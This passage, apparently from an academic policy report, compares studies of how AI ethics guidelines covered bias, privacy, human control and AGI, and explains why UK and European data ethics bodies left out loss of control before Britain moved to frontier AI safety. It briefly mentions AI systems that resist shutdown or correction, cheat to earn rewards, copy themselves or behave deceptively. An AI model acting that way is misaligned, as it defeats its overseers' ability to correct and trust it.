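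Hagendorff (2020) chose 22 major guidelines for *The Ethics of AI Ethics*. He classed three as governmental (the White House report, the EU guidelines and the OECD's principles) and the Beijing principles as a mixture of science, government and industry. He counted a guideline as covering an issue only if it discussed the issue in at least one paragraph, but relaxed this rule for very short texts. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld and colleagues (2020) sorted 36 documents from governments, companies and civil society into eight themes, including "human control of technology".

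The best evidence about governments comes from Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021). *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* covers 112 documents published between January 2016 and July 2019, including 54 from governments and intergovernmental bodies, 26 from the private sector and 32 from non-governmental organisations. Two people separately scored each document on 25 topics, giving 0 if a topic was absent, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive discussion. The team spent more than 40 hours settling disagreements between the coders.

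The table gives the share of documents that covered each topic and what the researchers included in that topic. Schiff and colleagues ranked topics by average score, and Zeng and colleagues compared coverage in charts, so their columns have no percentages.

| Topic | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Hagendorff (22) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) | Schiff and colleagues (112) | Zeng and colleagues (27) |
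|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 81%: justice and fairness, including access and redress | 82%: fairness, non-discrimination, justice | 100%: fairness and non-discrimination | Top five: bias and fairness | Words such as "bias" and "prejudice" |
| Privacy | 56%: privacy, personal or private information | 82%: privacy protection | 97%: privacy | Top five: privacy | Words such as "privacy" and "control the data" |
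| Transparency | 87%: includes explanation and disclosure | 73%: transparency, openness | 94%: transparency and explainability | Top five: transparency | Words such as "explainable" and "audit" |
| Safety | 71%: non-maleficence, including security and preventing harm | 73%: safety, cybersecurity | 81%: safety and security | Top five: safety and reliability | Words such as "safety", "test" and "human control" |
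| Human control | No category | 55%: human oversight, control, auditing | 69%: important decisions stay open to human review | Outside the top five and the bottom six | Counted under safety |
| AGI | No category | No category, but described as missing | No category | Bottom six: AGI and existential threats | Most do not cover it: "AGI", "superintelligence" |

Percentages in the same row are not directly comparable. The figure for privacy is 56 per cent in one study and 97 per cent in another, partly because the researchers chose different documents and grouped their contents differently. The order of topics is more reliable than any single figure.

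### Where AGI came in the rankings

Public documents in the Schiff collection covered an average of 16.6 of the 25 topics, compared with 12 for the private sector. Their average score across all 25 topics was 1.02, or 25.5 points per document, which is equivalent to discussing about nine topics in substance and mentioning about eight in passing. Documents this broad had room to cover remote risks, but across the whole collection, AGI and existential threats were among the six topics with the least attention, along with misinformation and the psychological effects of AI.

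Schiff and colleagues also found that most documents that discussed AGI and existential threats called them uncertain or unrealistic, and therefore not a current priority. The White House and House of Lords had done much the same. The AGI score measures how much a document discussed the subject, so a document with a whole section dismissing it would receive the full 2 points.

In December 2018, Zeng and colleagues reported that most of the 27 sets of principles they reviewed did not cover AGI or superintelligence, and they recommended long-term planning for both. Five months later, the Beijing principles, which Zeng helped to draft, included a principle headed "Long-term Planning".

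Hagendorff made the strongest claim about the omission, and it was wrong. In an earlier version of his paper, which covered 21 guidelines, he wrote that none of them discussed the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats, and called this the "most striking" omission (Hagendorff, 2019). But his sample included the White House report, which discusses superintelligence and human extinction, and the Beijing principles, which encourage research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. At least these two guidelines should have counted, even under his rule that a topic needed at least a paragraph of discussion except in very short texts.

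The mistake was easy to make because his table has no row for AGI, so he could not check the claim against a count as he could for privacy or fairness. In the published version he still described AGI as missing from the guidelines, but he now thought the omission justifiable because the technology was "purely speculative". He conceded that significant parts of the AI community considered AGI and its dangers likely, and that guidelines could discuss whether to prohibit some lines of research. He saw no good reason for the guidelines to have neglected the political abuse of AI and its hidden social and environmental harms.

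Whether a document omitted a topic is a separate question from whether the omission was justified. Several governments considered AGI and then moved on to other topics, but a reader who remembers only that Hagendorff found no discussion of it will think governments never considered it.

### When a loan review counts as human control

AGI is also a poor stand-in for loss of control because a system can resist correction without being generally intelligent. The "human control" categories seem closer to the subject, but they combine several senses of "control", and most official texts used the word in senses other than this one. The figures of 55 and 69 per cent therefore don't establish that more than half of the documents dealt with loss of control.

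A government guideline might let applicants who are refused a loan by software ask a member of staff to review the decision. If a loan officer then finds that the software misread an applicant's income, the officer can approve the loan. This gives a person control over that one decision. The rule does not address whether the bank could correct or stop software that acted against the bank's intentions, and nobody would think to ask this about ordinary loan software.

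Under Fjeld and colleagues' definition, the rule counts as human control of technology because it keeps an important decision open to human review. It would probably also be ticked in Hagendorff's row for "human oversight, control, auditing" if the guideline gave it a paragraph. In Jobin and colleagues' scheme, it would more naturally fit under justice and fairness, which includes the right to challenge a decision and obtain redress. Zeng's keywords would not match the rule as worded above, but it would count as safety if the drafter had called it "human control" over lending.

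In a hypothetical collection of 100 documents, sixty promise only human review of individual decisions, five ask only that developers make sure people can stop an AI system, five do both, and thirty do neither. A researcher who puts both ideas in one category will report that 70 per cent of the documents cover human control, close to the 69 per cent that Fjeld and colleagues found, although only 10 per cent deal with stopping a system. The researcher would report the same 70 per cent if sixty documents dealt only with stopping systems and five only with reviewing decisions.

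Zeng's keyword list puts "control the data" under privacy, so a promise that customers can manage their own records does not count toward the figure for safety. But "human control" and "controllability" are both under safety, whether the text is about a single decision or a whole system. The word "test" is also there, so a rule about any kind of software testing would count as coverage of safety.

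The category also includes auditing, so a document can get a tick without discussing loss of control. In the table from Hagendorff's earlier version, the *Principles for Accountable Algorithms*, written by researchers concerned with fairness and transparency, have a tick for human oversight, control and auditing. The White House report has none, although it described how people might lose control of AI.

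Safety categories are also a poor guide to how often the documents mentioned loss of control. Jobin and colleagues found that, in the documents that mentioned preventing harm, harm mainly meant discrimination, violations of privacy or bodily injury. Less common meanings included loss of skills, damage to infrastructure and the risk that technology might outpace regulation. They did not mention loss of control in their account of this principle. The neglected topics they discussed were sustainability, which 14 of the 84 documents covered, and solidarity, which 6 covered.

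The share of documents that dealt with loss of control in the plain sense was therefore probably well below the figures for human control. It may have been higher than the share that mentioned AGI, since a drafter could ask for a reliable way to shut down a factory robot without mentioning general intelligence. The published totals do not allow a more precise estimate.

### What the samples left out

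Hagendorff and Schiff's team both excluded documents on data ethics. Schiff's team considered them too broad to compare with documents on AI. Hagendorff also left out guidelines specifically about big data, algorithms or robots. These exclusions made sense for studies of AI ethics, but they removed texts like the Danish Expert Group's report, which did not discuss systems acting outside their intended task. Including such texts would probably lower the share of documents that mention loss of control.

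The language of the samples may have had the opposite effect. Hagendorff considered only guidelines in English and acknowledged a bias towards Western and northern countries. Schiff's team accepted translations if they were good enough, but most of the 25 countries in their collection were rich or powerful. Jobin and colleagues found no documents from African or South American countries apart from those of international organisations. Since Chinese and Japanese bodies wrote about controllability more readily than British or German ones, better coverage of Asian texts might raise the figures for control. Coders would also have to decide what "controllable" meant each time, which is difficult even for specialists in Chinese policy.

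A count of documents also doesn't show how much of each one is about the topic. The guidelines Hagendorff reviewed ranged from a 75-word list by Microsoft to a 108,092-word report by the engineering association IEEE, and a tick counts the same for both. The three-point scale used by Schiff's team is an improvement, but it doesn't distinguish a recommendation from a dismissal. An average of 0.5 on that scale could mean that half the documents mentioned a topic in passing, or that a quarter discussed it in depth and the rest didn't mention it.

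Principles are also easy to endorse. A ministry can endorse human control in one sentence without hiring anyone to work on it, while another may pay for research on safe shutdown and never mention it in a statement of principles. The first would look more committed in a study that counts endorsements of human control. Schiff's team considered recording whether documents proposed ways to monitor or evaluate organisations' actions, but found that the vast majority did not. Budgets, staff and commissioned research would be better evidence of priorities, though much harder to collect for 112 documents from 25 countries.

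### Recounting with a later definition

More recent work has not solved the coding problem. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) examines thirteen supranational documents, six of them coded by hand. It identifies 75 concepts, of which 18 appear in all six. It lists human oversight as a key code for the EU's AI Act of 2024 but not for the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines, even though "Human agency and oversight" was the first of the seven requirements in those guidelines. The difference may therefore reflect which codes the researchers considered important more than a change in European policy.

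Research on loss of control often has the same difficulty because it leaves "control" undefined, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out. The paper argues that people could lose control through disruption caused by AI even if no AI system gained it. A coder who took that view would have to look well beyond passages about rebellious machines. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and its 2026 successor define loss of control much more strictly, and their definitions would exclude nearly everything in the 2016 to 2019 documents except the discussions of superintelligence.

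Some official texts now use the phrase "loss of control", which makes the search easier. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which lists loss of control as a systemic risk. It also cites a bill by two US senators that would have the Department of Energy assess how likely loss of control is. A coder reading a text from 2018 has to recognise the idea in other words, such as the Japanese advice to test whether shutting a system down would work.

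Schiff's team published their data as the *AI Ethics Global Document Collection*, so the documents can be recounted. A coder could go through the 54 public documents again and record separately whether each one lets people challenge a decision, recommends a way to stop a system, or mentions that the system might resist. The loan rule would count only towards the first, and a stop button towards the second. Scoring the recommendations separately from the discussion would also show how often a government raised the danger without recommending a response.

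## Why the bodies chose these themes

Fairness, privacy and transparency ranked high in large counts of the topics in AI ethics documents, but these counts cannot explain why committees chose them. At least seven explanations are plausible, ranging from the history of data protection to a fear of ridicule. All seven fit the UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation fairly well, so the British case cannot show which of them mattered. Comparing bodies helps more, because a proposed cause that was present both in a body that named loss of control and in one that left it out cannot by itself explain the difference.

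| Body | Subject of its remit | Sponsor | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Data and AI | Digital and culture ministry | Absent from its themes and its 2020 survey of risks |
| Germany's Data Ethics Commission | Data, algorithms and AI | Interior and justice ministries | No recommendation |
| Denmark's Expert Group | Data | Business ministry | Not discussed |
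| Singapore's Advisory Council | AI and data | Regulator that also promotes the digital industry | Advised on a framework that covers taking over or safely shutting down some systems |
| EU High-Level Expert Group | AI | European Commission | Explained in the draft, cut short in the final text |
| European Group on Ethics | Science and new technologies | European Commission | Demanded human control and the ability to terminate systems |
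| China's expert committee | AI | Science ministry | Called for controllable systems and research on future risks |
| Japan's Conference toward AI Network Society | Networks of AI systems | Communications ministry | Named the risk and described tests |

Eight bodies are too few for statistical analysis, especially since they shared members and borrowed from each other. But one clear exception is enough to refute a claim that a particular cause always kept loss of control off the agenda.

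### Descent from the data protection debate

Officials tend to treat a new problem as an extension of one for which they already have a law, a regulator and a circle of experts. In Europe, that earlier problem was personal data. Hasselbalch, who drew on conversations with nine policymakers, advisers and civil servants, found that data ethics gained momentum in the final years of negotiations over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Many governments set up their data ethics bodies after the EU adopted the GDPR. The law left questions open, and people who had spent years arguing about privacy were available to discuss them.

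The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, had its own six-member Ethics Advisory Group, which began work in March 2016. According to the group's *Towards a digital ethics* (2018), the Supervisor had grounded the new digital ethics in the rights to privacy and data protection. AI was included as one of several trends that called for new thinking, along with big data, cloud computing and networked sensors.

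One of the group's examples was purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation should collect personal data only for a stated purpose. A supermarket that runs a learning algorithm over its loyalty card records may not know what it is looking for until the algorithm finds a pattern, which makes it hard to state a purpose beforehand. A committee that starts from this problem in data law has plenty of work without considering whether anyone can switch the algorithm off.

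The process was similar in Britain. The data protection regulator, the ICO, worked with DCMS on the plans for the Centre, and the British Academy and Royal Society found that the plans shared many of the aims of their own report on data management.

The comparison between bodies mostly supports this explanation. The British, German and Danish bodies, which all grew out of debates about data, said less about loss of control than the Japanese, Chinese and European groups that had other origins. Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher at Delft, worked with both kinds of group. He helped to write the Supervisor's report and also sat on the European Group on Ethics, whose statement that year demanded meaningful human control. His case suggests that a body's remit mattered more than which philosopher it chose.

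A body that started from AI rather than data could still end up with much the same themes. The House of Lords committee that reported in 2018 studied AI, but it dismissed superintelligence and turned to bias and data protection.

### The sponsoring ministries

Ministries mostly ask for advice on subjects within their powers, because they can use little other advice. Germany's interior and justice ministries sponsored a commission that included five law professors and wrote at length about liability. Denmark's business ministry asked how data ethics could give companies an advantage. The UK's DCMS was responsible for media as well as digital policy, and one of the first two reviews by its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was about online targeting.

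Sponsorship explains these differences of emphasis well, but it is a poor explanation for the shared omission. Japan's most explicit guidance on loss of control came from experts advising a communications ministry whose responsibilities overlapped with those of DCMS. The White House council could take up almost any subject, yet it still set superintelligence aside.

### Trust, adoption and the fear of underuse

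Several governments wanted ethics to make people trust AI enough to use it. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) made the fullest argument for this in *AI4People*, which reports the work of a committee of twelve experts. They pointed out that a society can misuse or overuse AI, but can also underuse it through fear, ignorance or overreaction, and they compared this to the public backlash against genetically modified crops. They thought people would accept AI only if its benefits seemed meaningful and its risks preventable, or at least open to insurance or redress.

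Underusing AI does harm that is easy to overlook. Suppose an AI system would help a region's radiologists find 50 more cancers a year, but worries about medical records stop the hospitals from buying it. Nobody will know which 50 patients it would have helped, so no newspaper will report what happened to them.

The British government shared this reasoning. DCMS's minister told the House of Lords that strong ethics "can be a driver of innovation". The department's consultation paper presented the Centre as one of three new AI organisations, alongside a council to promote the sector's growth and an office to drive the government's AI programme. According to DCMS, the government had promised the sector up to £0.95 billion in support. The Centre was to cost £9 million, about 1 per cent of that sum. In an essay on British industrial policy, the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation,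 describes growth as the main purpose of the strategies that led to the Centre.

If the purpose of ethics work is to reassure customers, it will naturally focus on what already worries them. Patients worried about their records, and job applicants worried about unfair software. In 2018, few of them would have refused a product because it might one day resist being switched off. Officials might also have feared that raising the subject would only alarm people, though this is an inference, since DCMS did not give it as a reason.

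A commercial purpose did not prevent other groups from discussing control. Floridi and Cowls's committee warned that people who delegate too much to AI may lose the ability to monitor it and correct its errors. It wanted delegation to be reversible, as when a pilot turns off the autopilot. Japan's Conference promised companies that its guidelines were non-regulatory and named loss of control in the same document. The wish for trust therefore explains why the bodies preferred voluntary codes and seals better than it explains why they left out control. It could even have been a reason to prepare for loss of control, because a serious accident with an AI system that nobody could stop would probably discourage adoption more than a biased recruitment tool would.

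### Reliance on existing regulators

DCMS wanted existing regulators to govern the applications of AI, and most respondents agreed that the Centre should look for gaps in the rules and leave regulation to others.

This arrangement favours problems that an existing institution is already responsible for. Some of Britain's regulators covered a single industry, and others covered one kind of harm across all industries. DCMS named two regulators as potential partners in this work, the ICO, which covered personal data, and the Competition and Markets Authority. A regulator could therefore take up a problem that affected every industry if it involved data or market power, but no regulator was responsible for checking whether a company could still correct its AI system.

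The *AI Barometer* is unusually direct evidence of the effect, since its sector-by-sector lists had no obvious place for a general risk. But Germany's Data Ethics Commission also made no recommendation on loss of control, even though it wanted rules for algorithmic systems in every sector, which is partly why industry objected. In China, by contrast, an expert committee called for controllable AI in general, while the government's first binding rules dealt with particular applications such as recommendation algorithms.

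### Scandals and measurable harms

Harms that journalists have documented have an advantage over predicted ones because they come with victims, figures and somebody to blame. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined software that American criminal courts used to predict reoffending. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) recounts that the software mislabelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. For example, if it wrongly flagged 20 of every 100 white defendants who did not reoffend, it would wrongly flag 40 of every 100 Black defendants who did not reoffend. A minister can quickly understand that comparison, and a regulator can repeat the test on other software.

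In 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling firm, had harvested information about millions of Facebook users without their knowledge, to target advertisements for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. That June, DCMS listed targeting first among its six themes, and respondents to its consultation suggested work on political campaigning. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) argues that such incidents drove AI policy more widely. It mentions the protests over a discriminatory algorithm in British visa processing and a Californian law that requires AI systems to identify themselves.

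The Cambridge Analytica scandal may have made targeting a higher priority for the UK Centre, but it did not lead to the Centre's creation. Ministers announced the Centre in November 2017, before the main revelations, and the manifesto commitment behind it came earlier.

Some scandals also had little effect. In the spring of 2018, journalists reported that Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage, and about 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest. Yet DCMS's summary of that summer's consultation does not mention military AI. A subject could also get onto an agenda without a scandal, as loss of control did when Japan's experts wrote about it in 2017.

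### Expert doubt and the fear of science fiction

Committee members who are not AI experts have good reason to listen to those who are, and many experts dismissed concerns about superintelligence. Baum reported in 2016 that many people in the field disliked the attention given to the topic, because existing AI was nowhere close to superintelligence and already raised problems of its own. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. The White House council gave expert opinion about timing as one of its reasons for leaving current policy alone, so this explanation, unlike most, comes from an official report rather than later interpretation.

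Fear of looking foolish is harder to establish, because few people would write it down, but there are hints of it. The interim chair of the Commons committee contrasted real AI with the robots of *Star Wars*, and respondents to the British consultation called AGI "futuristic". When the DCMS minister introduced the Centre to the House of Lords, he asked whether an algorithm should ever influence who is saved in a car crash, and assured members that such questions were no longer science fiction. Such dilemmas are very rare and largely hypothetical, but politicians could evidently present them as serious if they involved a product people expected to buy.

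Doubt about AGI also does not justify everything the bodies left out, because a system can resist interruption without being generally intelligent. Japan's experts mainly had narrow AI in mind when they recommended testing whether a shutdown would work. Elsewhere, people tended to treat loss of control as part of the debate about superintelligence, so a member who rejected the idea of superintelligence probably saw no need to consider loss of control.

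### The separation of civil and military AI

Autonomous weapons were the most concrete example of machines acting without human approval, but governments mostly discussed them outside the national data ethics bodies. Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes how this happened. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in early 2013. By the end of that year, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had agreed to discuss the subject at their meetings at the United Nations in Geneva. An open letter published in July 2015 eventually gathered 4,500 signatures from AI and robotics researchers.

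When the data ethics bodies opened, diplomats and defence ministries were already responsible for the question of human control over dangerous machines. Germany's defence ministry was studying AI separately from the ministries that sponsored the Data Ethics Commission, and the *AI Barometer* covered five sectors, none of them military. A civil committee could reasonably assume that somebody else was dealing with this question.

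However, the separation between civilian and military AI was far from complete. The European Group on Ethics borrowed the principle of meaningful human control from the weapons debate and applied it to civilian software. The EU expert group listed autonomous weapons among its critical concerns, and by 2021 the UK Centre was helping the Ministry of Defence write ethical principles.

More attention to weapons probably would not have led the civil bodies to consider loss of control either. The debate in Geneva was largely about whether a person should approve each attack. A missile that picks its own target and hits it may be doing exactly what its operators intended. Many people think permitting this would be terrible, but it is not a loss of control. The EU group discussed weapons and self-improving AGI in the same list, but its final text still dropped the explanation of how AGI might escape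 its designers' intentions.

### Why lobbying by AI researchers did not change the agendas

Some of the people who wanted governments to advise on AI were worried about its long-term safety. Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote in a footnote that the AI community had "proposed and advocated for" the UK Centre. If so, one might expect the UK Centre's agenda to reflect those worries.

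The claim is hard to test because Belfield cites no source for it and defines the AI community broadly enough to include engineers, graduate students, charity workers and campaigners. Some evidence supports it. Four research organisations, including Belfield's own, had proposed a commission on AI to the House of Commons in 2016, and DCMS's reading list included *A machine intelligence commission for the UK*, a paper from that year by the innovation foundation Nesta. But the RSS had also been campaigning for a Council for Data Ethics since 2016, and DCMS traced the Centre to the reports on data. Most likely, several groups asked for different bodies, and ministers created the one that the data specialists had described.

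Even if Belfield is right about the origins, the AI community had no single agenda to promote. The new groups that Belfield credits to it include OpenAI, which set out to reduce the danger from advanced AI, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias. Both could support a government centre on AI ethics but expect it to do quite different work. More than 8,000 people signed a 2015 open letter calling for AI to be safe and beneficial, a goal so broad that almost any ministry could endorse it without committing to much.

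Belfield uses the political scientist Mai'a Cross's five conditions under which experts are likely to persuade governments: the issue is uncertain and prominent; the experts have access to decision-makers; they get involved early; they are more credible and united than their opponents; and the subject suits existing institutions and offers respected quantitative data. Belfield concludes that the AI community as a whole largely met these conditions.

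For loss of control, two of them failed. The experts had access and were early. A researcher from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave evidence to MPs in 2016, and Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded Belfield's centre, sat on the EU expert group. But the experts were not united, as the dismissive remarks by other AI researchers show, and they had no figures comparable to ProPublica's. A campaigner against bias could tell a minister how often a specific program had made a specific mistake, while a safety researcher could offer an argument about future systems and some experiments with simple ones.

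The community had more success when it asked for something specific. In 2018, 50 researchers said they would stop working with the South Korean university KAIST over its links to an arms company, and KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. Google decided not to renew its drone contract. DCMS recorded no request that a new government centre test whether operators can interrupt AI systems, which would have been comparably specific.

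### Which explanations have good evidence

There is good evidence about why the bodies chose their themes. DCMS cited the calls for a data body, the need for trust and the role of existing regulators, and its respondents asked for action on harms already in the news. But a body's reasons for choosing bias and privacy may not explain why it left out loss of control, because a committee can usually add another theme.

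The evidence about the omission is less direct. Of the seven explanations, officials themselves gave only expert doubt as a reason for setting advanced AI aside, mainly in the reports of 2016 to 2018, before most of the data ethics bodies existed. The reliance on sectors has the next strongest support, at least for the UK, because the Centre's published method shows how a general risk would have dropped out. The descent from data protection is a strong inference because it fits most of the comparison between bodies. The influence of ministries on the omission, the fear of ridicule and the separation of military AI are weaker inferences, which minutes or early drafts might confirm or refute.

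Probably nobody had to decide to leave out loss of control. A civil servant drafting themes for the UK Centre in early 2018 would have read the reports on data, talked to the ICO and followed the news about Facebook. Each source would have suggested targeting, fairness or transparency.

### Was the omission a mistake?

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) describes a field split between "presentists", who wanted to focus on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who wanted to focus on long-term AI. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made the presentist case when she called the worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". People were already losing jobs and liberty because of faulty software, and governments knew enough to help them.

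Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish several reasons for this priority. Someone may want to help people alive today, think advanced AI is too distant or unpredictable to work on, or think present problems are just as serious. The first reason justifies ignoring advanced AI only if it will arrive after those people have died, and many of the researchers in the survey the White House cited thought it could well come sooner.

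Ng compared the problem with Mars, arguing that nobody had set foot on the planet, so "how can we productively worry about this problem ..." The objection is weak because researchers in 2018 could already build simple systems that cheated to earn a reward, and study how to interrupt a system without teaching it to resist. Stix and Maas raise a harder question, which is whether such failures are small versions of the problems that advanced AI will cause or whether studying them would teach us little about those problems. A government could fund research into that question without knowing the answer.

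The case for early preparation does not require AGI to be close. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warning by citing a survey to show that few experts expected superhuman AI soon. As Prunkl and Whittlestone recount, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed superhuman AI was imminent. The disagreement was really about how important the work was and how much starting early could achieve.

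Stix and Maas add a political reason for acting quickly. While a policy field is new, people can still redefine its problems, but this gets harder as the public and interest groups get used to the existing definitions. They warn that quarrels between experts can waste this period, and cite the nanotechnologists whose public dispute in 2003 left a caricature of their field. The argument is plausible, but it also supports caution, because a government that commits early to a mistaken picture of advanced AI may be stuck with it. Trained staff and a power to request information from developers would have stayed useful much longer than detailed rules written in 2018 for the systems of the day.

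Both sides also tend to assume that attention does some good. Green doubts this even for present harms. He argues that most technology ethics consists of abstract principles without enforcement, and that its practitioners concentrate on building systems better and seldom ask whether to build them. If Green is right, the data ethics bodies' focus on bias helped its victims less than presentists hoped, and having a few people work on control would have done those victims little harm.

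### Attempts to join the two sides

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) call the split between the two kinds of concern a mistake. They argue that policies and collaborations formed around current problems could greatly affect long-term outcomes, so people worried about the future have a reason to take part in them. They add that people working on current problems could use the forecasting and contingency planning of those focused on the long term.

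Prunkl and Whittlestone go further by separating four things that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The table applies these four dimensions to three problems as they might have looked in 2018.

| Dimension | Biased recruitment software | Public services that can no longer run without AI | Loss of control over a very capable system |
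|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing | Existing or slightly better | Much more advanced |
| Impacts | Immediate | Building up over a decade or more | Further off, and possibly permanent |
| Certainty | Well documented | Plausible but hardly measured | Disputed |
| Extremity | Serious for each applicant | Serious for a whole country | Possibly catastrophic |

The problems in the middle column fall between present scandals and stories about superintelligence. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such problems. The data ethics bodies had neglected them too, although they had identified some of the relevant risks. The *AI Barometer* listed excessive trust in algorithms and the loss of professional skills, but covered only the next three years. The bodies could have asked what either risk might lead to over fifteen years without taking a position on AGI.

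Stix and Maas propose a way to cooperate without settling the argument. They use an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. It suits cases where people share an urgent practical problem but will not resolve their disagreement soon. Their examples include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies could support. In AI policy, a power to inspect companies' systems might appeal to both a campaigner who wants to look for bias and a safety researcher who wants to know whether a system resists correction.

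An incompletely theorized agreement can easily favour one side once work begins. If the law creates inspectors without listing what they must test, they will probably start with bias, because they already know how to measure it. The EU expert group, which Stix helped to coordinate, reached something very like this kind of agreement in 2019. Its members disagreed about AGI but all accepted regular assessments of long-term concerns, though the group never published such an assessment.

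## The UK after 2021: from data ethics to frontier AI

The British government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, covered both present harms and long-term risks. It asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to work on assurance and the Office for Artificial Intelligence to assess long-term risk. Within two years ministers had closed the Centre's advisory board and committed £100 million to a new team that tested frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

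### Long-term risk in the 2021 Strategy

The government began its passage on the longer term on a sceptical note, observing that since the 1950s the promises of AI had always seemed "about 20 years away". It granted that AGI might sound like science fiction, but added that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". It would focus first on existing systems. It also took the "firm stance" that officials should watch the technology's progress, take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer AI in a "human-aligned direction". The House of Lords committee had been much more dismissive three years earlier.

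The government went further in the chapter on regulation, promising to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with people's. It distinguished the danger of bad actors using AI from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself", which use-based governance is poorly suited to address.

Ministers also warned that if AI were left to existing regulators, some issues might "fall between the gaps", and regulation might be "framed narrowly" around established laws such as data protection when the risks were much broader. The government was warning about regulators, but its warning is close to an official explanation of what had happened to the Centre's own agenda.

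The Strategy's chapter on governance ends with ten actions. The second was to publish the Centre's roadmap for AI assurance. The ninth was for the Office for AI to coordinate assessments of long-term risk, which included finding out how much technical expertise the government had. The tenth was for officials to work with national security, defence and leading researchers to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The government set a date of early 2022 for its white paper on regulation, but no date for the ninth or tenth action.

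Progress was slow, and Ritchie and colleagues judge that the regulatory focus stayed mainly on bias, transparency and jobs. In July 2022 ministers asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks", and most people at the time would have considered loss of control hypothetical. In its white paper of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the government said it was premature to regulate foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. That June the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had taken over AI policy and the Centre, employed about 1,500 civil servants, one of whom was a frontier AI researcher with three years' experience.

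### A taskforce changes its purpose

After the white paper, Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. This was about 22 times the Centre's budget for 2021/22, though it was not a yearly figure. The taskforce's original purpose was largely commercial. Ministers wanted Britain to have its own capabilities and to see "broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models".

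The Taskforce's purpose changed within weeks. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak and discussed existential risk. They also signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In June Sunak announced an international AI safety summit and moved the Taskforce towards AI safety. Its new chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly urged companies to slow the race to "God-like AI".

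On 7 September 2023 the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told MPs that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). In its first progress report, published the same day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven advisers. Three held national security posts, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The other two were Matt Clifford, the entrepreneur helping to prepare the summit, and a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. DCMS had wanted a much broader mix for the Centre's board.

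The new team also worked differently from the Centre, which had mostly consulted, surveyed and reviewed. Hogarth wanted researchers in government to test the models themselves, so that companies were not "marking their own homework". He measured progress by the researchers' combined experience at the frontier of AI, which rose from 3 years to 50 in eleven weeks and to 150 by the end of October. This measure is crude, since fifty people with three years each would score the same as ten people with fifteen, but it does show how little frontier experience the government had at the start.

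Frontier risk was a broader subject than loss of control. The first report's main examples were cyberattacks and biological threats, in which a person misuses a capable model. Loss of control came up only indirectly, through a partnership with ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without help. By the second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had made "loss of human control" one of four risk areas for its demonstrations at the summit, along with misuse, societal harm and unpredictable progress. It was also working with Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in language models. The Centre's *AI Barometer* had left out loss of control three years earlier.

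### The last meeting of the Centre's board

Two days before the renaming, on 5 September 2023, the Centre's advisory board met for the last time. Its interim chair was Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge. According to the minutes (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023), staff first described how they were helping with the government's work on AI safety. They were leading the response to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, designing a £1 million annual prize for AI research and supporting the summit.

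Members replied that "AI safety" was ambiguous and needed a clear definition. Staff explained that, for the Taskforce and the summit, "safety" referred to long-term frontier risks. In the *AI Barometer*, the Centre had used the same phrase for unsafe driverless cars and market crashes. Under the new meaning, a welfare algorithm that wrongly stopped someone's payments would no longer be a safety problem, however urgent the harm. The definition did not describe the Taskforce's work very well either, since an AI-assisted cyberattack could happen at any time.

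Board members also feared that the "AI Summit and Taskforce surge" would leave too few staff for the Centre's transparency standard for public-sector algorithms, and they wanted that work to keep its momentum. When a minister, Sir John Whittingdale, joined the meeting, they told him that the summit's framing might be divisive. They also asked how the department would support the Centre's work among its competing priorities on AI, and he thanked them, but no answer is recorded. The minutes are evidence of the board's concern, but they do not record how many staff had moved to other work.

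### The closure and two accounts of it

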